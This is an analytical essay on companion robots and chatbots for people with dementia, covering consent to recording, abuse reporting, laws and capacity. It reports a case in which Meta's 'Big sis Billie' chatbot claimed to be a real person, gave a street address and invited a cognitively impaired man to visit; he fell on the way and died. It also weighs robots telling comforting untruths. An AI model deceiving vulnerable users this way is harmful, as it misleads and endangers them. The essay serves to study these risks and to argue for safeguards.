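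Heavy use could also replace time with other people. Omidi and colleagues cite a four-week study of 981 adults recruited online, in which those who used ChatGPT for longer each day were slightly lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. The researchers didn't randomly assign how long people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. It seems sensible to limit how often a robot starts a conversation each day and to have it encourage users to contact other people, as Intuition Robotics says it does with ElliQ.

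A user who thinks of a robot as a friend has a strong reason to keep paying for it, which gives the company commercial power even if the robot never advertises anything. ElliQ, for example, stops working without a monthly subscription, and a customer who cancels and doesn't return the device within 45 days owes $1,500. In its ethics code, the company promises never to exploit the relationship to sell more products or services. But its privacy policy permits promotional messages and allows the company to share anonymised information with advertisers. A user with dementia may find it hard to tell a friendly suggestion from a sales message.

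### When a resident reports pain or abuse

ElliQ can tell a user's main contact that she is in pain or feeling unwell, if she consents. It isn't an emergency device, and its privacy policy allows the company to share information in an emergency but doesn't require it to. Telling the main contact works well if that person is a caring daughter, but not if that person is taking the user's money or leaving her without food.

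Andromeda hasn't settled what Abi should share. MassRobotics, reposting a profile of the company, asks whether the robot should alert staff when a resident says she isn't taking her medication, then raises the harder case of a resident who is upset about a particular member of staff: "Who does Abi serve in that situation?" Andromeda says its conversations with nursing homes will help it decide where Abi can safely share more. But the homes are its customers, and a manager may not want a robot that documents complaints against the home, so residents and outside safeguarding officials should have a say too.

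The case for passing on complaints is particularly strong for residents who don't speak the staff's language. One provider tracked 104 Abi sessions, and in 88% of them someone spoke a language other than English. People with dementia often return to their first language, so a robot that speaks Mandarin might be the only listener in the building that understands when a resident says her hip hurts. *Mecwacare expands Genesis Abi robot rollout for aged care homes* (Watson, 2025) reports that Abi's newer version also has an autonomous mode, so there may be no staff nearby to notice that a resident is upset.

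If a resident tells the robot about a problem and it responds sympathetically but nothing happens, she could be worse off than if she had said nothing, because she may think she has reported the problem and not tell anyone else. Nobody watched the footage at Muckamore, but that didn't give patients the false belief that they had told someone.

### Comforting untruths

A widow with dementia may ask a robot when her husband will be home. If it tells her he is dead, she may grieve as though hearing it for the first time, forget, and ask again an hour later. One argument for a comforting untruth is that the truth hurts her every time and does her no lasting good. Many human carers would let her believe he is coming home for this reason.

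The case against robots telling white lies to people with dementia is partly about trust and dignity. A woman who learns in a clearer moment that the robot has been humouring her may stop believing anything it tells her, and she might reasonably feel insulted. A human carer who tells a white lie can watch her face, change course and explain the decision to the family afterwards, whereas a robot can repeat the same lie to thousands of people without anyone judging whether it suits each of them.

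Dementia Australia's *Exploring the ethics of technology and AI in dementia care* acknowledges that such technologies can improve mood and reduce agitation, but also raises the risks of deception and loss of dignity. It describes a project to write guidelines with people who have dementia.

Intuition Robotics says ElliQ must never pass itself off as human. The robot reminds users that it is a robot, especially if they seem confused. Berlinger and colleagues, two of whom work for the company, praise this as authenticity. The rule is good for most of ElliQ's intended users, but for someone who forgets the reminder within minutes, it could become another distressing correction. It also covers only what the robot is, so it doesn't settle what to say about the dead husband.

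The robot could often avoid the choice by asking the widow what her husband is like. This lets her talk about him without the robot lying. It won't always work, because some people will insist on an answer. In that case, a family who knows the person well is a better guide than a general rule.

Untruths about a resident's current care are much harder to defend than telling her that her husband is at work, which may spare her pain. A resident wrongly told that she has had lunch could go hungry. A robot shouldn't say anything about meals, pills, visitors or help on the way unless it has reliable information. Such untruths would also make the log unreliable as evidence. An investigator who read "your daughter came this morning" couldn't tell whether the visit had happened or the robot had made it up to calm the resident.

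### What a transcript leaves out

Zhao and colleagues compared participants' speech with their gaze and facial expressions. They used GPT-4o to classify each remark as on or off topic, and another model to rate facial expressions from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The results for four of the eleven participants show that speech alone can be misleading.

| Participant | Remarks on topic | Time looking at robot or tablet | Average expression |
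|---|---|---|---|
| P07 | 83% | 45% | −0.47 |
| P08 | 93% | 100% | +0.30 |
| P10 | 0% | 100% | 0.00 |
| P15 | 33% | 100% | +0.92 |

P07 talked about his photographs for 24 minutes, which would look like a success in a transcript, but he looked away more than half the time and his expression was often negative. P15 said little that was relevant but apparently smiled through most of the conversation. Software can misread faces, particularly when dementia has changed how someone shows emotion, so P07 may only have been concentrating, but a person in the room could have asked him. A transcript also omits tone of voice, which can change the meaning of a phrase like "I'm fine".

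The words themselves may be wrong. Engineers measure this with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

In a test of spoken commands from 83 older adults, OpenAI's Whisper software had an error rate of 21% for speakers with dementia and about 8% for those without cognitive impairment. Suppose a resident says, "Nobody came when I rang last night." If each word independently had a 21% chance of being wrong, Whisper would get all seven right only 19% of the time, compared with 56% at an 8% error rate. Most mistakes would leave the meaning clear, but changing "nobody" to "somebody" would reverse it. Keeping the audio would let someone check the transcript, but would intrude more on the resident's privacy.

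A conversation can also go well when the software interprets little of it correctly. In one study in Chan and colleagues' review, conversations with a pair of robots lasted almost 13 minutes on average despite an error rate of 0.778. Such conversations may be pleasant, but their transcripts would be almost useless as evidence.

A robot's transcripts don't record the visits that staff don't make because the robot is there. A promotional article by Women Love Tech says staff can concentrate on medical care "without worrying about social isolation" because Abi keeps residents happy, although Brown insists that the robot doesn't replace people. A worker who stops for a chat may also notice a full cup out of reach or the smell of a wet bed, but a robot could chat cheerfully about music with the same resident and leave a log with no sign of either problem.

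A home that relied on conversation logs would learn least about residents who can barely speak, because their logs would contain the least. Neglect is a particular concern for these residents because, in the Japanese figures, it made up a larger share of confirmed harm among people with the most severe dementia.

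## A chatbot that misled a man with cognitive impairment

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit "Big sis Billie", a chatbot on Meta's Facebook Messenger that he believed was a young woman in New York. He fell on the way to the train and died three days later. He had used the chatbot on his phone at home, and it was not a care robot or part of his care. But the app kept a log of the conversation, which nobody who could have protected him read until he was on life support.

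The account comes from *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation based on interviews with the family and the chat transcript they supplied. Meta declined to comment on the death.

### The conversation

Wongbandue had no diagnosis of dementia. He had a stroke in 2017 and recovered physically, but his family said he never regained enough focus to cook professionally or even at home. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

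The chat was about a thousand words long and began when he typed the letter "T", apparently by mistake. His messages were often garbled, and he wrote that he'd had a stroke and was confused. At first he addressed Billie as a sister, which was how Meta presented the character. The chatbot turned the conversation romantic and proposed meeting in person. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him a street address and a door code.

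Messenger displayed a warning at the top of the chat that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the character's name in small type. A blue tick, which Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic, also appeared beside the profile picture.

### What the family knew

On the morning of 25 March, Linda saw her husband packing for New York. He no longer knew anyone there and brushed off her questions, so she suspected that someone was luring him to the city to rob him. Their daughter, Julie, tried to talk him out of going by phone. Linda distracted him with an errand and finally hid his phone. In the early evening their son called the police, who told Linda they couldn't stop him from leaving but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He set off at 8:45 p.m. The family watched the tracker move about two miles and stop near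 a university car park, where he had fallen.

They looked through his phone the next day. They found nothing in his calls or texts, but when they opened Messenger, Billie's messages were at the top of the inbox. Linda asked who Billie was, and Julie told her it was an AI.

The family therefore knew about the trip for most of a day without knowing that the friend was a machine. Linda had access to the messages when she hid the phone, but she had no reason to look for a chatbot.

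The truth might not have kept him at home, since he had already resisted his wife, his daughter and the police. Julie thinks he probably wouldn't have believed someone was waiting for him if the chatbot hadn't said it was real. That is plausible, because he kept asking, which suggests he had doubts. The fall was partly bad luck, since he could have tripped on any walk in the dark, but he was only there, hurrying with a suitcase, because of the invitation.

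### What Meta's rules allowed

Horwitz also obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it, according to the articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The rules didn't restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them, or require their answers to be accurate. One example of an acceptable answer was the claim that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals.

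Although the document didn't prohibit lying, it gave no instruction to lie, and it said that its examples weren't necessarily ideal. But Meta created Billie itself, whereas users make most of the chatbots on its platforms. Two people familiar with the meetings also told Horwitz that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

The rules had also permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta deleted that provision after Reuters asked about it, but at the time it kept the ones allowing false information and romantic role play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie invited a Reuters reporter to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

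Public attention then moved largely to children. The day after Reuters published, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. In his *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he demanded records on several risks, including in-person meetings, but did not mention Wongbandue. Zuckerberg turned down an invitation to testify, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025). The changes Meta made that August were for teenagers (The Decoder, *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*). The Decoder reports that Meta later cut off teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether.

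Robert Mahari, a Stanford researcher, pointed out in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that the victim was an adult, and he worried that policymakers would put too much weight on age limits.

### What could have stopped the trip

The simplest safeguard would have been to check the chatbot's messages before sending them. Software could block any message in which the chatbot gives an address as its own or claims to be a person, since both are always false. Nobody would have to read the messages or guess at the user's health. Some adults would lose a chatbot that stays in character whatever they ask, but that seems a small loss.

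Software could also have responded to what Wongbandue wrote. He mentioned his stroke and his confusion, and he asked whether Billie was real. After any of these messages, it could have left the role play and said plainly, "This is a computer program. Nobody will be there to meet you." This again intrudes fairly little on privacy if the software keeps no note that the user seems confused. If it keeps one, Meta would hold a guess about his cognitive health, which an advertiser or a scammer would find valuable.

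Having an employee review the chat would have invaded his privacy much more, because a stranger would have read intimate messages. It might not have helped either. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that Facebook and Instagram users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Those reports were about human fraudsters, but Meta could have ignored a warning about Billie too, much as nobody watched the footage at Muckamore.

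Linda already knew that he was leaving, but she didn't know that there was nobody to visit. An alert to a relative would have supplied that information. Horwitz doesn't give the dates of the messages, so it isn't clear whether an alert sent with the invitation would have arrived days or only hours before the trip.

However, Wongbandue was an adult whom nobody had found to lack decision-making capacity, and he might have hated for his wife to see the flirtatious messages. Many other adults arrange dates with chatbots knowing that the dates are imaginary. If, hypothetically, one in a thousand users who arranged such dates believed they were real, alerting relatives every time would expose the private role-play of 999 people to reach one person in danger.

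Users would lose less privacy if they chose the contact in advance, perhaps a daughter rather than a wife, and if the alert left out the transcript. Julie would have learned enough from "Your father may be planning to meet an AI character." But people would have to choose a contact before they needed one, and Wongbandue, whose first message was a typo, probably wouldn't have thought to do so.

Storing conversations for later review also carries a risk, because someone who agrees to let one company keep a conversation can't know who will own it later. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and therapists, is in bankruptcy. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale because the company holds private conversations about users' mental health and relationships (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections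 in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)).

### What the new laws would have required

Several American states now regulate companion chatbots, software that maintains a human-like relationship with a user. The table shows what triggers a duty under four of these laws and what each would have required in a conversation like Wongbandue's if he had lived in that state.

| Law | In force | What triggers a duty | Result in a case like this |
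|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | 5 November 2025 | The start of a conversation and every three hours; signs of suicide or self-harm | A notice much like the one he had |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | A reasonable person would think the chatbot human; signs of suicide or self-harm; a user known to be a minor | Perhaps a notice |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | The start of a conversation and every three hours; signs of suicide or self-harm; a chatbot claiming to be human | Notices, and measures to stop the claim to be real |
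| New York, 2026 | 1 January 2027 | A user under 18 | Nothing |

*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires the company to tell users that they aren't talking to a human. The line at the top of Wongbandue's chat arguably did so already. The law's three-hour reminder might never have appeared, because even at ten words a minute the entire exchange would have taken 100 minutes. The law also protects only people using a chatbot within New York, and Wongbandue lived in New Jersey. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law*, New Jersey has a broader chatbot law that isn't aimed at companions.

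Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the company must tell an adult that a chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. A reasonable person might notice the letters "AI", or find it suspicious that Billie lived at 123 Main Street, so the company could argue that it owes no notice to a user with cognitive impairment, who most needs one. A court might disagree, given the blue tick and the claim to be real. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply the test. The law does let injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives families a remedy, while New York's 2025 law leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

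Both laws also require companies to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Wongbandue showed none, although he wrote that he wouldn't die before meeting Billie and that he was going to have a heart attack. A crude filter might have responded to those words with a suicide hotline number. Neither law requires the company to tell anyone else.

SB 243 also doesn't require a company to act when a user reports mistreatment, for example if a woman tells her companion robot that a carer hit her. The law probably covers such robots, because it exempts voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to stir emotions.

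Washington's law fits this case best. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 24 March 2026, almost a year after the fall. The version in Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, and from otherwise contradicting the notice that it isn't human. Inviting a user to an apartment arguably contradicts that notice. Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law* confirms that the signed law keeps this protection for users of all ages. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Oregon has passed a companion-chatbot law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

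New York then banned chatbots from doing much of what Billie did, but only with children. The law, signed on 28 October 2026, forbids a chatbot to suggest to anyone under 18 that it is a real person with emotions or has an actual relationship with the user (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The chatbot and internet bills that California's governor signed in September were also meant to protect children (Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

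There is a practical reason for singling out children. A company can ask for a date of birth, but it can't easily find out who has a cognitive impairment, and testing users for one would be intrusive. Washington's rule covers everyone, so a company doesn't have to identify users with an impairment.

### Notices and impaired users

A notice protects a user only if he sees it, understands it, remembers it and applies it when the chatbot invites him out. Wongbandue could apparently still ask the right question, so a true answer each time he asked would probably have helped him more than a reminder at set intervals. The answer would have come when he had doubts, and from the character he trusted.

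Someone with more advanced dementia might read "this is a computer program" and still pack a suitcase to go and meet it. More notices wouldn't prevent that, so the safeguard has to be a limit on what the chatbot may do, such as a rule against inviting people anywhere.

### Finding other cases

One death can't show how often chatbots mislead people with cognitive impairment. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults, but this doesn't show how many of those adults were old or impaired.

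Such cases are probably easy to miss. Horwitz learned of this one from an email that said "Meta AI killed my relative", according to the podcast 7am (2026). The AI Incident Database did not add the death (*Incident 1180*, 2025) until 20 August 2025, six days after Reuters published its story and almost five months after he died. If the family had checked only his calls and texts, the death would have looked like an accident involving a confused old man. When an impaired person comes to harm on the way to meet a stranger, investigators should ask the family's permission to check the chat apps too.

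## Who can agree to recording when the resident cannot

Nobody had assessed whether Thongbue Wongbandue could make his own decisions, so his wife had no clear right to read his messages. Staff in a care home usually know which residents have dementia, but a diagnosis doesn't determine who may agree to a recording. Doreen Platt, an invented resident of an English care home, is 84 and has moderate dementia. She enjoys talking to a robot that visits her room most afternoons. The home wants to store the conversations for a year so staff can check them for signs of neglect.

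### Helping her decide

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, staff in England and Wales must assume that Doreen can make a decision unless they show that she can't, and they must give her all practicable help before concluding that. To decide about the recordings, she has to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. She lacks capacity only if an impairment of her mind or brain prevents her from doing this. Northern Ireland's test is materially the same, according to the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026).

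Capacity always relates to a particular decision. In *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, Largent, Morain and Karlawish (2026) advise American researchers never to say that someone lacks capacity without naming the decision she can't make. Doreen may well be able to choose whether to talk to the robot this afternoon, but not whether a company may keep her words for a year. She may also be able to choose who should make that second decision for her, because naming a trusted person often takes less understanding than weighing the risks herself.

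Largent and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a memory aid made people with mild dementia better able to consent to research. Doreen's dementia is more advanced, so she might benefit less. Staff could still give her a card stating that the robot is a machine, that the home keeps what she tells it, who may read it, and that she can refuse recording and still talk to it. They should avoid asking her in the late afternoon, when symptoms often worsen. Asking "Who could read what you tell it?" would test her understanding better than asking whether she understands.

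In a New Zealand study, *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, care-home residents chose a support person, met a researcher to ask questions and had time to think. The consent form recorded who was present and let participants say whether they wanted to continue if they later became less able to consent. It would be useful to ask Doreen the same question.

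Doreen's decision can be valid even if she understands the card at ten o'clock and has forgotten it by lunch, because the Act allows for people who retain information only briefly. But the recording would continue long after she forgot agreeing to it. *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia*, a review of wearable devices, quotes a warning that people who forget why they are being monitored can become anxious and even destroy the equipment. The home would therefore have to keep asking her whether she agrees to the recording.

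### Who decides if she can't

Doreen's daughter, Gail, holds a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, so she can make decisions about her mother's care when Doreen can't. Without one, being next of kin wouldn't give Gail that power, and the home would normally decide after consulting her.

Either way, the decision has to be in Doreen's best interests, which in English law cover more than her health. Whoever decides must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, including anything relevant she wrote down while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced her decision.

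In American research ethics, as Largent and colleagues explain, a proxy should first try to make the choice the person would have made, which they call substituted judgment. The proxy considers what would be best for her only if too little is known about what she would have chosen. If Doreen had kept her diary locked all her life and told her neighbours nothing, substituted judgment would nearly settle the matter against recording. In England, her reserve would count heavily, but Gail could weigh it against, say, an unexplained loss of weight.

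Studies have repeatedly found that what proxies think people want doesn't always match what those people say they want. Largent and colleagues find some reassurance in a survey in which most older Americans would give a proxy at least some leeway. But proxies may tend to err towards approving monitoring. Berridge (2024), in *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place*, describes a study in which older people and their adult children assessed location tracking, motion sensors and webcams. Whenever a parent and child disagreed, the child was the one in favour. Every child also underestimated how well the parent could understand what the devices do. If Gail is typical, she is more likely to approve a recording her mother would have refused than to refuse one her mother would have wanted.

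The home also has an interest in the decision. It might want the logs to defend itself against complaints, or not want them because they could document neglect. An independent advocate would be useful when the home is making the decision or when Gail has something to hide. The Court of Protection, which handles cases about people who lack capacity, can decide serious disputes.

### Asking early

It would have been better to ask Doreen a few years ago. Berridge's team at the University of Washington built an online tool called Let's Talk Tech for asking people while their dementia is still mild. The person and a relative or other care partner work through it together in one sitting. It explains location tracking, activity sensors, webcams and AI companions, prompts the two to discuss them, and produces a written summary of what the person with dementia wants.

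In *Preliminary Efficacy of Let's Talk Tech*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2023) tested the program with 29 people with Alzheimer's disease and the care partners they lived with. The care partners' knowledge of the other person's preferences became 30.5% more accurate, according to Berridge's slides, and they felt better prepared to make decisions. Care partners reported understanding all four kinds of technology better, while the people with Alzheimer's disease reported understanding only two of them better.

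These results are promising but limited. The study had no control group, and Berridge's team was testing its own tool. The partners had also just discussed the answers, so their improved accuracy doesn't show that they would remember those answers, let alone follow them, three years later. Testing that would be most useful. The University of Washington's *Let's Talk Tech* lists funding until May 2026 for a further study of how the tool works.

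The pilot's most useful result for Doreen's home may be what the 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease said they wanted to control:

| Preference | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know if someone is using a technology to monitor me (one answer missing) | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| To stop using a technology if I become uncomfortable with it | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| To be able to pause it when I want privacy | 25 | 4 | 0 |
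| To be asked again in case my feelings change | 21 | 3 | 5 |

Nearly all of them wanted to know about monitoring, which is a good argument against hiding it from a resident just because she would soon forget. Five didn't want to be asked again, so even asking for consent repeatedly won't suit everyone.

A written preference is useful only if people can find it. In a later study, *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks*, Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025) showed a report from the tool to 32 clinicians at specialist clinics, and 30 wanted to receive such reports for their own patients. Among 15 care partners, 10 wanted to share their reports with relatives and 8 with clinicians. A resident who moves into a home should presumably bring her report too.

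Suppose Doreen had written that a talking robot would be fine but that nobody should keep what she told it. Today she chats to the robot cheerfully and doesn't mention the storage. She enjoys the conversation, but there is no sign that she has any view on the log, so her enjoyment isn't evidence that she has changed her mind about it. Even if her present happiness matters more than a form she no longer remembers, the home can respect both her happiness and her written wish by letting her talk to the robot and storing nothing.

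### When she says stop

Suppose Doreen pushes the robot away or tells it to stop. Ethicists call this objection "dissent", and they use "assent" for agreement from someone who can't give valid consent. A person needs at least a little understanding to assent, but can dissent without it, and normally without giving a reason.

Dissent can be hard to recognise, because a resident who walks out may dislike the robot, need the toilet or be agitated for some other reason. Largent and colleagues recommend trying to relieve the distress, perhaps with advice from someone who knows her. If she keeps objecting after a reasonable effort, they say her refusal should usually be final, even if her proxy agrees to the research. They allow narrow exceptions, for instance when a study offers a benefit she can't get any other way. Their advice is about research, and care is different because staff sometimes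 have to wash or treat someone who resists. But storing a conversation is much closer to research than to changing a wet bed, because Doreen loses nothing she urgently needs if it stops.

Some researchers already work this way. In *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement*, a 2026 study on a specialist dementia ward, an assistant asked patients for verbal assent and watched their faces and body language for signs of dissent. The researchers recorded no names or medical record numbers, so the patients risked much less than Doreen would.

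Repeated asking can also produce a yes that means very little. Suppose Doreen's answer depends on her mood and she agrees 30% of the time. A worker who asks on up to five different days and stops at the first yes has an 83% chance of getting one (1 − 0.7⁵). Gail would then see a form that records only her mother's yes. The home should also record every no, and decide before it starts asking how many refusals it will treat as final.

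The robot should stop recording as soon as anyone says "stop", and leave it to a person to find out why. It should do this even if Gail had agreed to the recording, or Doreen had agreed to it herself years earlier, because neither of them could have known how it would feel to Doreen now.

### Does monitoring take away her liberty?

Until this year, constant monitoring could help turn an ordinary care placement into a deprivation of liberty, which article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows only with legal safeguards. Under the "acid test" the Supreme Court set in *Cheshire West* (2014), a person who couldn't consent to living somewhere was deprived of liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and wasn't free to leave. Her home then needed formal authorisation, and she could challenge it in court.

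On 2 June 2026, seven justices unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. Constant supervision is now one factor among many in deciding whether someone is deprived of their liberty. A court also considers how long the restrictions last, how they affect the person, what they are for, how normal the person's surroundings are and whether the person objects. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, note that the justices regarded locking a care home's doors to stop residents wandering into the street as a fairly limited restriction.

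A later case suggests that recording is unlikely to matter much when a court decides whether someone has been deprived of their liberty. Mental Health Law Online's *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* (2026) describes a young man whose restrictions included CCTV, locked doors and a member of staff awake beside him around the clock. The judge found that he was not deprived of his liberty. AR has a learning disability and autism, not dementia, and such cases depend on their facts. Still, storing Doreen's conversations restricts her movements less than CCTV does, so it would hardly affect a court's decision about her.

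What she says in those conversations might affect it a great deal, because objections now matter more. The Department of Health and Social Care's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), lists trying to leave and pushing staff away as possible objections. It also warns that compliance isn't necessarily consent, since a resident may fear the consequences or not want to be a burden. If Doreen tells the robot every evening that she wants to go home, the log contains evidence an assessor ought to know about.

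Assessors can miss a resident's objections. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) describes TW, a care-home resident who repeatedly objected to living there but complained mainly to people from outside the home, not to staff. A very experienced assessor who couldn't engage with her concluded that she wasn't deprived of her liberty. The local authority then took a neutral position in court, partly because the assessor might not have had all the relevant information. A resident like TW might tell a robot about objections she doesn't raise with her carers.

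A home could also misuse a log by presenting an hour of happy talk about dance bands as proof that Doreen accepts living there. The Supreme Court did make it easier to find that a person accepts her living arrangements. She needs only a basic awareness of them and some way to show whether she is happy. But nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. The ruling is also about physical liberty, so a smile at the robot does not authorise a company to keep Doreen's words. The justices also said that sedatives are relevant because they can suppress objections. More speculatively, a robot might have a similar effect if it changed the subject whenever Doreen asked to go home.

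Three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The government expects the ruling to reduce authorisations significantly. Each authorisation brings in an outsider who might ask about the robot, so fewer authorisations would mean fewer chances to notice a recording that a resident dislikes. The justices thought wanting regular reviews was no reason to stretch the definition of detention. That is fair as a matter of law, but it doesn't replace the reviews.

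Doreen would have to rely mainly on her right to a private life under article 8 of the Convention. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) reports a judgment about twin sisters whose care didn't deprive them of liberty. The judge held that ordinary care law protected their private lives through advocates, safeguarding duties and reviews of their care plans. He rejected the argument that someone independent of the state also had to check the restrictions. The main check on recording Doreen is therefore probably her care review, provided the reviewer knows that the robot stores anything.

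### Roommates, visitors and staff

Care rooms are often shared, and even a single room has visitors. *Regulating Privacy in Public/Private Space* (Levy, Kilgour and Berridge, 2019) compares the rules of the seven American states that then regulated cameras in nursing home rooms. No federal law regulated these cameras, but federal rules give residents a right to privacy in phone calls, visits and family meetings. A robot that listens during a visit could undermine that right.

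If Doreen lived in Illinois, the state's law on electronic monitoring would handle several of her problems quite well. It covers cameras and audio recorders installed in a resident's room, but it is unclear whether it covers a robot that moves between rooms. A proxy such as Gail could agree only if a physician found that Doreen couldn't understand the monitoring and if Doreen hadn't objected. Gail would first have to ask Doreen in front of an employee, explain who could see the recordings and tell her that she could refuse. Doreen could refuse in words or with a visible sign. If Gail was acting as a daughter, without power of attorney, she would also need her siblings' written consent. One gap is that a guardian with full powers doesn't have to ask the resident first.

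Illinois requires the roommate's consent, and she may set conditions, such as pointing the camera away from her bed. If she refuses, the home has to try to offer one of the two residents another room. In South Korea, a single refusal also stops filming in a shared bedroom. Pointing an ordinary microphone elsewhere, however, would not keep it from picking up a roommate six feet away. The Illinois law also lets her require that the sound be turned off, but then there would be nothing of Doreen's conversation to store.

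Some states, including California and Washington, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. Health privacy law adds little protection, because HIPAA doesn't cover companies that sell devices directly to consumers.

In the UK, data protection law treats what Doreen says about her painful hip as health data. The home may use it only if it meets an extra condition, such as having explicit consent or needing the data to provide health or social care. The Irish guidance considers consent a weak basis for filming, and it is just as weak here because Doreen depends on the home. Without consent, the home would have to show that it needs a year of her conversations to care for her. That will be difficult until someone shows that such logs help find neglect.

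The robot also collects data about people who never agreed to talk to it. If a visiting friend mentions her own cancer treatment, the home then holds her health data too. A notice on the door is better than nothing, but pausing the robot whenever someone else comes in would protect visitors and staff much better. However, a paused robot would not record a worker insulting the resident.

Berridge informally surveyed investigators from Washington State's adult protective services, which look into abuse of adults. Of the 41 who listed concerns about monitoring devices, 31 hadn't known what to recommend when someone couldn't consent to a device, and 36 had worried that their visits might not be private. A resident may withdraw an accusation, or never make it, if she thinks the home will hear the interview afterwards.

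### What people tell a robot

A camera only records what happens in front of it, while a robot encourages people to say more by asking questions, remembering the answers and responding kindly. Doreen might tell it about a baby she gave up at 19, or about her son's drinking. A year of video from her bedroom could be humiliating, but it would be unlikely to contain either secret.

People can easily forget that a company is involved. *When AI Feels Like a Confidant*, from the Community Data Science Collective, reports interviews with long-term users of AI companions, who often treated what they told the companion as private between the two of them. Those users presumably knew they were talking to software, but Doreen may not always remember that she is.

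Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *AI Companion Robot Data Sharing*, surveyed 825 adults with an average age of 64. In normal circumstances, 45.2% would be comfortable with a small companion robot. Only 15% were at least somewhat comfortable with the idea of one recording their conversations, but 52.8% would probably want it to read their facial expressions for signs of emotion. The gap between these last two figures may be partly due to differences in how the questions were worded. Another possible reason is that facial expressions reveal less about a person's family than conversations do. The respondents came from an online panel and were not people with moderate dementia, but the results give care homes little reason to assume that residents won't mind being recorded.

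Whether recording is acceptable depends largely on who reads the log. One older person in *Development and User-Centered Evaluation of Smart Systems for Loneliness Monitoring* said of her daughter, "I certainly don't want her using an app to monitor me." Another participant wanted others to know after three weeks alone and a breakdown, but not after skipping a coffee morning. In a focus group for *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, a man imagined a retirement home where he could ask the robot what Karin had just told it. A robot that visits dozens of residents needs to be able to keep one resident's answers from another.

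The worst person to read the transcripts would be someone Doreen is afraid of. Suppose Gail is stealing from her, and Doreen tells the robot that Gail has her bank card. Video of Gail going through the handbag would be evidence against her, but if she read a transcript, she would learn that her mother had noticed. She could then cancel the robot's visits or frighten Doreen into silence. Attorneys like Gail can generally ask to see the data of the person they act for. Under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, an organisation can withhold health data from a court-appointed decision-maker if the person gave it expecting that the decision-maker wouldn't see it. But the wording doesn't mention attorneys, and a remark about a bank card isn't health data.

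A simple precaution is to separate the power to agree to a log from the right to read it. Gail might decide whether the home may store a log, but only a safeguarding officer independent of the home and the family could read it. This would also stop managers from reading complaints about their own staff.

The robot could also ask Doreen about one remark at a time, for example, "Shall I tell the nurse about your hip?" She can probably answer that, even if she can't weigh up whether to have her recordings stored for a year. In *Voice Assistants for Mental Health Services*, homebound older adults wanted to consent each time a voice assistant shared something with a caregiver, because what they were willing to share changed from day to day.

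### If nobody keeps anything

The best argument for a log is that Doreen may have no other way to complain. If nobody came when she rang last night, she might tell the robot in the morning and have forgotten by the afternoon. A home that refuses all logs to protect her dignity also protects any worker who ignored her, and it may never have asked whether she cares more about her dignity or about neglect being noticed. We can't infer from her lifelong reserve about her diary that she would rather lie in a wet bed than let anyone know.

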